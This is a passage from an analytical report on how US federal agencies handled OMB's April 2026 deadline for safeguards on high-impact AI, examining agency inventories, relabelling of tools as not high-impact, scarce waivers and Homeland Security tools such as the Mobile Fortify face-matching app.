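Checking the final part of the test, that the system stayed off, requires following the system over several years, which is difficult because many entries have no stable identification number. OMB's 2024 file had no column for one, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack one. OMB's instructions allow agencies to delete the numbers from their public lists.

Das and colleagues had to match entries mainly by name. They linked 1,162 uses with identical or nearly identical titles. For the rest, they scored possible pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were, then reviewed the most promising pairs by hand and accepted another 170. That made 1,332 matches, or 62 percent of the 2,133 uses in the 2024 inventory.

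The other 801 uses from 2024 have no known successor. Only 56 entries marked as retired in 2025 remain unmatched, so recorded retirements can explain at most 56 of the 801. Agencies may have renamed or merged the others, moved them to the separate commercial file, or dropped them without the "retired" entry that OMB requires. Das and colleagues therefore did not treat a missing match as evidence that a use had ended. An agency could have shut down a noncompliant system without leaving a visible record, although there is no particular reason to think this was common.

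If an agency brought a tool back under another name after its one year on the list as "retired", a reader would probably also mistake it for a new system. Two uses that agencies had marked as retired in 2024 were listed as deployed in 2025.

The missing numbers also make it harder to find out what happened to the 206 uses with extensions. OMB dropped its question about extensions from the 2025 questionnaire, so counting how many of those uses agencies later retired requires matching the two lists first.

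### What a self-reported list can show about halts

The inventory is better evidence of systems that an agency should have stopped than of systems that it did stop. An agency gains nothing by falsely reporting that a safeguard is unfinished, so an "in progress" answer is fairly credible. If a version of the inventory updated after April 3, 2026 lists a high-impact use as deployed, with its impact assessment still in progress and no waiver, the agency is running a system that it was supposed to switch off, unless the entry is out of date. This evidence is available only while the agency labels the use high-impact, because without the label it doesn't have to answer the questions about safeguards.

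Journalists and auditors can use the retired entries to decide which systems to ask about, but evidence of an actual halt has to come from elsewhere. An agency that ended a tool to save money would file the same entry as one that ended it for lack of an impact assessment. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers and a public history that keeps retired entries visible and shows when each system ran. With those changes, readers could establish that a system ran, stopped and stayed off, but they would not learn why it stopped unless OMB also asked agencies for the reason.

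## Systems relabelled as not high-impact

An agency with a high-impact tool that lacks safeguards can add them, waive them or switch the tool off. It can also decide that the tool is not high-impact after all. The halt requirement then no longer applies, and the agency can keep using the tool without answering the inventory's questions about safeguards.

Researchers can find out how often agencies relabel systems as not high-impact by comparing the labels agencies gave the same tools in 2024 and 2025. But the meaning of the label also changed between those years.

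### How the threshold moved

Young's definition and Vought's both use the test of "a principal basis", and FedScoop calls the two "relatively similar". Brookings describes a move from AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that is "the principal basis" for it, but this is true only of the lists of presumed purposes.

The narrower presumption does little to settle doubtful cases. To know whether it applies, an agency must first decide whether the AI is a principal basis for a decision, which is most of what the agency has to work out anyway. In a footnote, Vought adds that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without meeting the definition.

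Neither director defined "principal basis", but both wrote "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have more than one. An agency that asks whether AI is *the* principal basis applies a stricter test than the one in either memo.

### A tip-ranking tool under both memos

Suppose a law enforcement agency receives 1,000 tips a week. A tool scores each tip by how likely it is to describe a real threat. An investigator then reads the tips in order of score and decides which to pursue.

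The FBI has a similar system. A 2023 Justice Department inventory quoted by FedScoop describes scores that predict whether a call or electronic tip "has lead value". The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* quotes the bureau's director as writing that every tip receives such a value, so that the most threatening calls reach examiners.

Both directors listed law enforcement risk assessments about individuals, and a score for a tip that names someone is arguably one. Under Young's memo, the tool would start with the label because its ranking significantly influences which tips get attention. Under Vought's, the agency can argue that the score was not a principal basis for any decision or action, because the investigator read the tip and acted on its contents. The agency's chief AI officer could have reached the same conclusion under Young's memo, but only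 after a documented risk assessment that went to OMB.

The answer also depends on which decision the agency considers. If investigators read all 1,000 tips, the score affects only the order in which they read them, although even a delay could matter if a tip concerns an attack planned for that day. If they have time for only 400, the score alone determines which 600 go unread, so it is clearly a principal basis for not acting on those tips.

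Both directors, Young and Vought, recognised this kind of case when they included a tool that "silently declines to take an action" in their descriptions of AI's risks. But neither put that phrase in the definition of covered AI, so an agency can more easily consider only the decisions its staff knowingly make. According to the 2023 inventory, the FBI also used its scores to screen social media posts, so some low-scoring posts may never have reached a person.

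### What happened to the labels

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name, and 207 of them had a rights- or safety-impacting label in 2024. Agencies labelled 175 of these (85 percent) high-impact in 2025 and removed the label from the other 32. Eight matched uses gained the label for the first time, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

Nine of the 32 relabelled systems were for Justice Department law enforcement. Some use machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices or to support investigations. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason for relabelling was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

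These numbers are not evidence that agencies emptied the high-impact category to escape the rule. The government-wide total of uses labelled high-impact rose from 351 to 445, and 262 of the 445 were new or unmatched in the Brookings comparison. Agencies also kept the label on many tools whose safeguards were unfinished, including every deployed high-impact use at the FBI.

But the comparison covers only the 207 matched uses, which are 59 percent of the 351 that had a label in 2024. If agencies removed labels from the rest at the same rate, they removed about 54 in total rather than 32. The true rate could be higher, because an agency that rethinks a tool may also rename it, and matching by name would then miss it. The data also mostly reflect what agencies reported in January 2026, so changes made around the April deadline are probably missing.

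Brookings does not report how many of the 32 uses that lost the high-impact label were operating without a required safeguard. Only those uses could have faced a shutdown, so 32 is not the number of shutdowns avoided.

### The 110 determinations

The 2025 inventory introduced a separate answer for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Agencies gave that answer for 110 uses, FedScoop reported. These are not among the 445 uses labelled high-impact, as AI Analytics warns anyone searching the data for the words "high-impact". Agencies gave the new answer about once for every four uses they labelled high-impact.

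The 110 may include tools that were new in 2025 and so had no earlier label to change. The count may also leave out tools that agencies simply marked "not high-impact" because they decided that the presumption never applied.

Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies had relied on the "principal basis" wording, which she called "extremely narrow". Friedler, the former Biden adviser, thought the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said that AI often informs a person who then makes the decision, and that it "can be really hard to tell" whether the AI's output was a principal basis. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

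Her question is easier to answer, but it would cover far more tools, because even a search engine that finds a claimant's file is part of the process. People who commented on Young's draft in 2023 had already objected that parts of the definitions could cover innocuous uses, according to OMB's reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB adjusted the wording but declined to replace the definitions with an exhaustive list, because the risk depends heavily on context.

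### Avoiding the rule or correcting a label

The first reason to think relabelling is a way to avoid the halt requirement is that it is easy. The agency needs only a written finding, and the official who signs it may work in the office that depends on the tool. The tool can then affect people as it did before, without the safeguards.

The reply is that many of the 2024 labels were too broad. Agencies applied them under a new rule with a wide presumption, and a cautious official would have labelled anything doubtful. The Department of Justice said in its *AI Inventory* (2025) that it had applied the presumptions and would reassess its labels on a rolling basis. Removing a wrong label frees staff to work on tools that can hurt someone. Overly broad labelling would also explain why four times as many matched uses lost the label as gained it, since correcting it mostly means removing labels.

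Both accounts can be true of the same tool, since an agency may check a label and find it mistaken only because it faces a deadline. Relabelling matters most for the halt requirement when the tool has a real effect on people, a safeguard was missing, and only the label changed.

The Energy Department's changes look mostly like corrections. In its April 2026 inventory, it removed the high-impact label from the two deployed uses that had it, FedScoop reported. Both were Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, which staff can use to build their own AI assistants.

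OMB lists drafting documents and summarising reports among the uses so common that agencies can report them in bulk. It is hard to see why the office assistant was labelled high-impact unless the laboratory relied on it for consequential decisions. Copilot Studio is a less clear case, because its risk depends on what staff build with it.

The timing still looks awkward because Energy removed these two labels only when the safeguards were due. The department already had a working group and a checklist for identifying high-impact AI in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). It did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

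The **Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)** first posted its list on February 10, 2026, and posted a new version on April 7, four days after the deadline, according to the dates on its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). The new version no longer labelled an AI-powered records management system as high-impact.

A system that files documents probably didn't need the high-impact label, though one that decides which records to release or destroy might. The EPA kept the label on its one remaining deployed high-impact use, which had not met all the requirements. An agency trying to escape the rule would have had good reason to relabel that one too. This makes it more likely that the EPA was correcting a mistake. The EPA told FedScoop in general terms that it was confirming the status of its AI uses and applying the necessary oversight, which does not explain the change.

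NASA identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided they did not meet the criteria. Spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that all of the agency's AI uses had completed an impact assessment. If so, NASA did some of the most demanding work for these three anyway, and relabelling them saved it less effort than if it had skipped the assessments. This fits fairly well with the explanation that NASA was correcting its initial classification.

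The Justice Department's nine law enforcement uses are the most likely cases of relabelling to avoid the rules. A tool that triages threats, like the tip-ranking tool, can affect whom the FBI investigates and how quickly it responds to danger. It is hard to call such a tool harmless, even if an agency can argue that it is not a principal basis for a decision.

The relabelled tools may also have lacked safeguards. The FBI had not finished the required practices for the deployed uses it still labelled high-impact, so it probably had not finished them for tools it considered exempt. But the evidence doesn't establish that any of the nine was noncompliant, or that Justice removed the labels because of noncompliance. The department may have sincerely read the definition narrowly, though the people affected by these tools would still lose the safeguards.

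### The advice on hiring tools

Agencies received more encouragement to read the definition narrowly in August 2026. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), advised them that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, names four:

- drafting job announcements and related material;
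- supporting the evaluation of applicants, including résumé screening;
- checking a hiring file for errors before a final offer;
- analysing completed hiring in aggregate.

The first and last are easy to defend because a draft announcement that an expert checks, or a chart of average hiring times, rarely decides anyone's application. Applicant evaluation is harder to defend. Kupor accepts that OMB presumes résumé screening is high-impact but argues that agencies can usually overcome the presumption. In his view, the AI may find and summarise evidence that an applicant is qualified, as long as an official reviews the whole application and justifies the decision from the original documents.

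His test depends on what actually justifies the decision. If officials sign off on the AI's output without reviewing the record themselves, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact. He is more lenient about tools that score or rank candidates. These can also avoid the high-impact label if each score traces back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and an official can review how the tool reached it, even "in summary form". But an official could confirm that a score follows the plan without forming an independent view of the candidate.

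Kupor provides model wording for the written finding, with a box to tick for "not high-impact". He notes that the advice is OPM's own view, developed in consultation with OMB, and that Vought's memo takes precedence if the two conflict. Tools not labelled high-impact must still meet other hiring rules, including those on veterans' preference and access for disabled applicants.

OPM presents the memo as a correction. In its blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM says that other agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard and that federal hiring takes 87 days on average. The first claim directly supports the over-labelling account, but it comes from an agency that wants more AI in hiring, and it gives agencies a reason to remove labels.

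Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that the treatment of applicant evaluations was the "most striking example" of a wider problem. A tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still fall outside the safeguards. He saw the same reasoning in several agencies' inventories, and FedScoop has reported it at the departments of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security.

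Kupor's conditions would address much of this criticism if officials followed them. But an official who reads every application in full saves little time by using an AI summary. The more time the tool saves, the more likely it is that officials rely on its output and that the agency should treat it as high-impact. Agencies could check for this reliance by recording how often officials reject the AI's recommendation and how long they spend on each application. A finding that officials decide independently would be hard to believe if they almost never disagreed with the AI and spent only seconds on each application.

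## What agencies said and published at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put safeguards in place for their high-impact AI or stop using it. Around that date, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and compared the replies with the inventories the agencies had posted. This is the closest thing to a survey of how agencies responded to the deadline. Some agencies told FedScoop that they had stopped or removed noncompliant uses, but none said which ones.

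### Who answered

FedScoop's article covers 15 agencies by name. Six gave some kind of answer: NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs (VA), and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The Energy Department didn't reply but had posted a new inventory. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services (HHS), Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) neither replied nor posted an update. The other three, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration, had identified no high-impact uses, so they had nothing to bring into compliance.

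FedScoop did not report what it heard from the remaining agencies, so the response rate is unknown. Its article also does not mention the Social Security Administration, which had labelled nine AI uses high-impact.

VA was the only large user of high-impact AI that replied to FedScoop. The other agencies that replied had only a few such uses each. By AI Analytics' count of OMB's 2025 file, VA had 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, and the six agencies that did not reply had about 200, nearly all at Justice, DHS and Energy.

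### Two agencies that said they had removed uses

The Labor Department came closest to saying that the rule had worked. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had no active noncompliant AI uses and had "paused or discontinued" any that fell short of federal standards. The spokesperson did not say how many had fallen short, and the statement would be true even if none had.

The Department of Labor's inventory page lists 28 individual uses, of which 20 are deployed, seven are in pre-deployment and one is a pilot. None is marked as paused or retired, but this doesn't establish whether Labor paused or discontinued any. Labor could have moved a paused tool back to pre-deployment, since OMB's form has no status for a pause, and a discontinued tool might not appear as "retired" until the next annual list. Or the spokesperson may have been describing a policy that Labor never had to apply.

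Labor's claim covers very little AI. Its earlier inventory had no risk levels, and the new one labels only one use as high-impact, a deployed tool that removes personal information from text. Some of its other tools seem more closely tied to decisions about people. One extracts data from forms that people file to keep their benefits and picks out the cases that need human review. If nobody reviews the other cases, the tool could well be a principal basis for continuing or ending someone's payments.

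NASA's answer is harder to reconcile with its inventory. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had removed uses that did not meet requirements and that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails. But in the inventory it posted the week before FedScoop's article, NASA reported that it was still developing monitoring protocols for that use and had not completed an independent review. Federal rules require both monitoring and an independent review, which is part of the impact assessment.

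NASA told FedScoop later in April that impact assessments were complete for all its AI uses. That could be consistent with the list it had posted if NASA finished the work in between, but it would have had only days to do so. NASA may also count an assessment as complete before anyone has reviewed it.

"Removed" is ambiguous too. NASA may have taken tools out of service or only taken entries off its list. OMB lets agencies delete uses that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, and NASA had recently added hundreds of research projects, many of which might not have belonged there. A switched-off tool should stay on the list for a year as "retired".

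### Veterans Affairs

VA's answer matters more because VA runs far more high-impact AI. The department told FedScoop that it had complied and uploaded a new inventory without announcing it. VA filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. The 90 include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopy and breast exam results.

The gap between 90 and VA's total of 215 comes mostly from tools that were retired or not fully deployed, not from missing paperwork. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 174 high-impact VA tools in development or operation, so most of the other 41 had probably been retired. VA had fully deployed 94 of the 174 before the update. The other 80 or so were pilots or still in development, so VA could leave their safeguard fields empty.

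A completed field also does not show that a safeguard is in place. OMB's form has nine questions about safeguards, and officials can answer eight of them from a menu. Agencies have given answers that include "In progress." VA's completed fields are better evidence than its earlier blanks, but they are self-reported, and FedScoop did not report how many of the 90 uses had every practice in place.

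The four AI uses that VA reclassified around the deadline are the strongest candidates for enforcement that this report found. VA had listed them as deployed and high-impact. FedScoop reported that VA moved them to "pre-deployment or retired", without saying how many went to each. If staff stopped using all four because a safeguard was missing, VA did what the rule requires. But if clinicians kept using a tool after VA moved it to "pre-deployment", VA changed only the tool's listed status. VA might also have listed a tool as deployed by mistake in January and then corrected the entry. Even if all four were real shutdowns, VA would have kept 90 of its 94 deployed high-impact tools.

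### Agencies that reported no shutdowns

A State Department spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had not decommissioned any of its AI uses, but its April inventory listed one high-impact use as retired. State had listed that use as a pilot earlier in the year, so the spokesperson may have meant that the department had not retired any tools in regular use. Properly certified pilots were exempt from the minimum practices, which makes it less likely that State ended this one to comply with them.

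State kept two other high-impact AI uses. Both had some of the required safeguards, but the inventory had no information about an appeal process for either. Agencies only have to offer an appeal "when appropriate". Other agencies have answered that the law precludes an appeal process or that one doesn't apply, but State gave no such reason.

GSA published its inventory later than other agencies. A spokesperson told FedScoop that GSA had not had to terminate any AI use for noncompliance so far. People outside the agency cannot tell whether any should have been terminated, because GSA's inventory does not sort uses by risk. OMB's list of inventory fields includes one for whether each use is high-impact.

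The EPA was the most candid of the six agencies, telling FedScoop that it was still checking its AI uses and would take "any necessary corrective actions". Its April 7 inventory listed one deployed high-impact use that lacked required practices. The EPA should have switched that tool off four days earlier, unless it had waived those practices or the entry was out of date.

### The five agencies without an update

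Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and DHS had posted no update when FedScoop published its findings. Together they had about 170 of the government's 445 high-impact AI uses, almost all at Justice and DHS.

An old inventory or a blank field doesn't prove that an agency missed the deadline, because the agency may have finished its safeguards or turned a tool off without publishing the change. OMB said agencies "must" update their inventories to reflect compliance, but it added "as appropriate", so the instruction doesn't clearly require them to publish every change.

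DHS had the best excuse for being late, because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse the department from its legal obligations, because "people knew this deadline was coming up". According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS posted an update in late July.

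FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that Justice had still not posted one in August. This is the most serious gap among the late agencies. In January, the FBI had still not finished the safeguards for its nine deployed high-impact uses. MeriTalk reported that other parts of the department had not completed theirs either, though they described all the requirements as underway. One of the department's high-impact tools, PATTERN, predicts how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. FedScoop reports that Justice has used an AI version since July 2025. The public cannot tell from Justice's January inventory whether the department completed the safeguards for these tools or ran the tools without them after April 3.

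The FBI has kept approving new AI uses. Katie Noyes, its chief AI officer, said at a conference in August that the bureau had 139, compared with 50 in its January inventory, and that some would count as high-impact. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. Noyes also described a review board that tests each use, and said some have to go "back to the drawing board". Such a board can keep an unsafe tool from going into service, but Noyes did not mention the FBI turning off a tool already in use.

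HHS had less to update because it labelled only two uses high-impact, both in pre-deployment. The legal commentary site JD Supra reports that the department had promised in its compliance plan to apply risk management practices to high-impact AI by April 3. In June, HHS's inventory page still listed its last review date as January 29.

One of those two labels looks doubtful. The tool, iVeri-Fi, checks people's identities for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the HHS agency that runs the two big public health insurance programmes. In the inventory entry quoted in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, HHS describes the tool as making "the adjudication decision" without explaining which decision that is. HHS also wrote there that a contractor began using the tool in 2024 and that it was already part of a system for staff who handle eligibility. If so,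 the tool was in service, whatever its listed stage, and it needed either the safeguards or a valid exemption by April 3.

Commerce had left the high-impact category out of its 2025 inventory. It has since revised its inventory page, mainly to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order of September 29, 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* page does not mention high-impact uses, safeguards or waivers. The Department of Justice's *Super Intelligence* page uses the same term and refers readers to the annual inventory, but does not mention an update for the April deadline.

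The Department of Transportation (2022) keeps its inventory in the government's public data catalogue. The listing once gave February 1, 2026 as the date of its last change. The department changed it again on September 2, five months after the deadline, but the period it covers still ends on January 28. It is unclear whether the department added safeguards to old entries or only edited the description. A separate list of common commercial uses, the Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), changed on October 22 and still covers only October and November 2025.

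In a July policy, the Department of Transportation (2026) committed to keeping a public inventory and retiring AI that is "no longer suitable or viable" for its purpose. That wording is broad enough to cover both a tool without safeguards and one that is merely obsolete.

### Why so few waivers appeared

An agency could lawfully keep using a high-impact tool without one of the safeguards if it had a waiver. Public summaries of active waivers were due on April 3, the same day as the safeguards.

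Hardly any waivers appeared in the agencies' inventories. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers, and that a few listed them as an option but never used them. In 2024, a guest on Federal News Network had called the waiver criteria "highly subjective and potentially also overbroad" and expected law enforcement agencies in particular to overuse waivers.

FedScoop describes one waiver, for a tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from earlier work. In answer to the question about independent review, Energy wrote that its chief AI officer had waived it and told OMB. But Energy also classified the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed neither the review nor a waiver.

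The only clear example of a waiver, the Department of Energy's, may not be real, because someone may have picked the wrong answer to the multiple-choice question about independent review. Energy may also have waived the review first and changed the label afterwards, or its chief AI officer may have been unusually careful. The department's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page links to the inventory but doesn't summarize the waiver or its justification.

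Much of VA's AI may have needed no waivers because its safeguards were complete. That explanation for the shortage of waivers doesn't work for the EPA or NASA. Both published inventories with unfinished safeguards for high-impact uses, and FedScoop did not report that either had waivers.

The conditions for a waiver probably explain more. A waiver depends on the harm that meeting a requirement would cause, so being late is not enough. An agency halfway through an impact assessment can hardly argue that finishing it would be dangerous. The extensions available in 2024 were gone, so an agency that was merely behind schedule had to stop using the tool or break the rule.

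Waivers also burden an agency more than the alternatives do. The chief AI officer has to keep renewing each waiver and defend it in public, whereas another official can relabel the tool. Leaving an entry unfinished requires no signature, and no agency in FedScoop's account described any consequence for doing so.

More waivers could be a good sign, because each one would mean that an official had noticed a missing safeguard and accepted responsibility for running the tool without it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach, and that they could indicate "how risk management implementation is really going".

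Agencies may have granted waivers without publishing them. An agency with no waivers can remove this doubt by saying so. VA's inspector general, for example, states on its *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* page that it had no high-impact determinations or waivers for its own office's AI as of November 2025. If every agency posted a dated statement like this, readers would know whether a missing waiver summary meant that the agency had no waivers or that it had not published them.

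### Outcomes by agency

In this table, "silence" means the agency did not answer FedScoop. The last column covers only evidence from the agency's answer and its inventory around the deadline.

| Agency | Statement | Document | Evidence of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | It paused or discontinued any noncompliant uses | One high-impact use, still deployed | Statement only, with no tool named |
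| VA | It complied | Safeguard fields filled in for 90 uses; four others no longer deployed | Document, with no reason given |
| NASA | It removed noncompliant uses; its high-impact use has guardrails | Monitoring and independent review unfinished | Statement only, with no tool named |
| State | It decommissioned nothing | One pilot retired; no appeal information for two uses | Document, but for a pilot |
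| GSA | It has not had to terminate any use | No risk levels | None; the agency reports no halts |
| EPA | It is still checking its uses | One deployed high-impact use short of the requirements | None |
| Energy | Silence | Two uses relabelled; one puzzling waiver | None |
| DHS | Silence | No update until late July | None at the deadline |
| Justice | Silence | No update by August | None |
| HHS | Silence | Page last reviewed in January, as of June | None |
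| Commerce | Silence | No update at the deadline; page reworded in the autumn | None |
| Transportation | Silence | No update at the deadline; record changed in September | None |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | No answer reported | No high-impact uses identified | None needed, if the labels are right |

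## Homeland Security's inventory before and after the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not answer FedScoop's questions about the April 3 deadline, but its inventories are probably the fullest public record of how one agency responded to it. DHS posted an inventory of its AI uses on January 28, 2026, and an updated one in late July. Comparing the two shows which tools DHS relabelled, moved back to a trial or dropped.

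The update may describe DHS's AI as it stood before July. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) calls it a June 12 update, and the latest launch FedScoop mentions from it was on June 11. DHS may have finished the file in mid-June and posted it about six weeks later. If so, the file describes the department's AI ten weeks after the deadline.

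### The labels in January

DHS had 205 active AI uses in January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It labelled 51 of them high-impact and 108 not high-impact. It had presumed the other 46 were high-impact, then determined that they weren't.

That is nearly one such determination for every high-impact label, compared with about one for every four labels across the government. DHS made roughly two-fifths of the government's 110 determinations. The nature of its work explains some of this, because Vought's list of presumed purposes includes biometric identification, social media monitoring and risk assessments of foreign nationals. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 86 law enforcement uses at DHS, 35 of them high-impact. But a department whose uses often meet the presumption doesn't have to reject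 it so often.

DHS usually explained that the AI supports a decision without being a principal basis for it. One example is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that extracts addresses from records such as warrants. Officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use the addresses to find people they may deport. DHS wrote that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format, and that officers check each lead before acting on it.

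Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. Vought's memo partly supports her, because AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Still, thorough review can matter, since an officer who checks each address against the original warrant is relying on the warrant. If officers go to the address the tool extracts without checking it, that address looks much more like a principal basis for the visit, and an extraction error could bring them to the wrong door. DHS determined that ELITE was not high-impact, so the rule did not require it to add safeguards or switch the tool off by April 3.

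### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people. ICE told its deportation officers to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to a leaked email described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

An officer photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) systems. Software from NEC converts the face into a biometric template, a numerical description that a computer can compare with stored ones. The app then returns possible matches with names and dates of birth, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used them while detaining suspected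 undocumented immigrants and American protesters, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

Testing is important for a search of that size. At a hypothetical error rate of one wrong match in every ten million pairs of faces, a search through 1.2 billion images would produce about 120 wrong matches. A real system may search fewer images or show only the closest matches, but an officer still needs to know how often the top result is the wrong person.

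In January, DHS listed the app as high-impact at both ICE and CBP, and in use since May 2025. ICE was still working on its impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential impacts. FedScoop reported that ICE was also still developing ways to monitor the app for security problems and violations of privacy or civil liberties, and had no fail-safe or appeal process. MeriTalk reported that the independent evaluation and officer training were also unfinished. These gaps affect five of the seven minimum practices, although the memo does not require a fail-safe or an appeal in every case.

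The updated inventory still lists the app as deployed and high-impact. EconoTimes reports that ICE's answer about monitoring is now "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". ICE gives no monitoring results or error rate. EconoTimes does not report whether ICE finished the impact assessment or added a fail-safe or an appeal. FedScoop found that DHS had "generally" filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, so ICE may well have reported progress on those too.

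ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. CBP could have tested them, but it had mainly used this kind of technology at ports of entry. A test with airport cameras may reveal little about how well the models match a phone photograph taken on a dark street. Vought's memo treats a major change in where or how an agency uses AI as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations misleading, and requires impact assessments to provide for reassessment after such a change.

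Before the inventory came out, the Electronic Privacy Information Center said in a coalition letter (EPIC, 2025) that ICE had not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify. That assessment is separate from the AI impact assessment, so its absence would not by itself trigger the halt requirement.

If ICE had not completed the missing safeguards by April 3, nine weeks after the January inventory, it had to switch the app off until it did. Neither inventory records an interruption in the app's use.

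### Whether new tools had a year of grace

ICE started using Mobile Fortify a month after Vought signed his memo. The memo is not entirely clear on whether ICE could lawfully launch the tool without the safeguards.

On the permissive reading, a tool launched in May 2025 could run for more than ten months before it had to comply. Vought's memo covers both "new and existing AI" and gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI. The table at the end of the memo gives the same period for implementing them, and OMB's inventory instructions also list April 3, 2026 as the implementation deadline.

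On the strict reading of the memo, the one-year grace period covered only tools already in use. The memo requires agencies to complete an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case" and calls the required testing "pre-deployment". Agencies can meet those requirements on time only for tools they haven't yet launched. The sentence telling agencies to discontinue noncompliant uses also has no date of its own. Under this reading, ICE would have broken the rule on the first day it used Mobile Fortify, and again in January 2026, when it began screening résumés with a tool still undergoing pre-deployment testing.

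The strict reading fits the word "before" better. Under the permissive reading, agencies could have spent a year launching untested tools and testing them afterwards. But OMB wrote both the memo and the inventory instructions, and in both it set a single date for high-impact AI, for new and old tools alike. OMB probably applied the permissive reading, and an official who did the same would have had a reasonable defence.

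The two readings lead to the same result after April 3, 2026. From that day, a high-impact tool needed the safeguards, a waiver or a valid pilot exemption, regardless of when the agency launched it.

### What changed between the two inventories

The table lists the main changes to tools that DHS did not retire, along with their consequences for the halt requirement.

| Tool | January inventory | Updated inventory | Whether DHS had to stop using it |
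|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify (ICE) | Deployed, high-impact, several safeguards unfinished | Deployed, high-impact, monitoring established | Yes, on April 3, if any required safeguard was still missing |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed, high-impact, safeguards in progress | Pilot, high-impact, safeguard fields empty | Not if it is a valid pilot |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact, safeguard fields filled in | Determined not high-impact, no reason given, fields empty | Not if the determination is correct |
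| Consular Consolidated Database | High-impact | Determined not high-impact, with a reason | Not if the determination is correct |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment | Deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | Yes, on April 3, if any required safeguard was still missing |
| Answer Engine | Not labelled high-impact | High-impact, in use since June 11 | Yes, from its launch, if any required safeguard was missing |
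| AskTSA | Deployed | No entry | Only if it was high-impact and lacked a safeguard |

DHS also marked four uses as retired, including ICE's résumé screener and the Hurricane Score.

#### The licence plate tool

ICE uses the licence plate tool to find vehicle movements and patterns that investigators might otherwise miss. In January, every safeguard field for it read "in progress". ICE then reclassified the tool as a pilot and deleted those answers, without giving a reason. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the old answers had been thin but that deleting them "leaves more questions than it answers".

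Once the tool was reclassified as a pilot, ICE did not have to fill in the fields. The reclassification is harder to justify, because the pilot exemption is for "proposed" uses and DHS had already listed the tool as deployed.

Two other explanations are more favourable. ICE may have restricted the tool to a small trial, and so stopped most of its use. Or the January entry may have been wrong, and the tool had been a pilot since it started in September 2025. The start date doesn't settle this, because OMB's form uses the same field for the date a tool became operational and the date a pilot began.

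A valid pilot also needs a certification from the department's chief AI officer. DHS must keep a central record of these certifications, so it should be able to show when the officer approved this one and with what limits. If the pilot had no certification and the tool's safeguards were still unfinished, ICE had to switch the tool off on April 3.

DHS has used the pilot label for long periods before, even though pilots are supposed to be of "limited" duration. In January it listed FLIR 280 HD, a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water, as a pilot after about 16 months of operation. It has since retired the tool.

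#### The relabelled tools

CBP's traveler identity tool lost its high-impact label and its answers about safeguards in the same update. Bowman said this may be "the most troubling entry in the set" because CBP had done the work on safeguards and then deleted the evidence of it.

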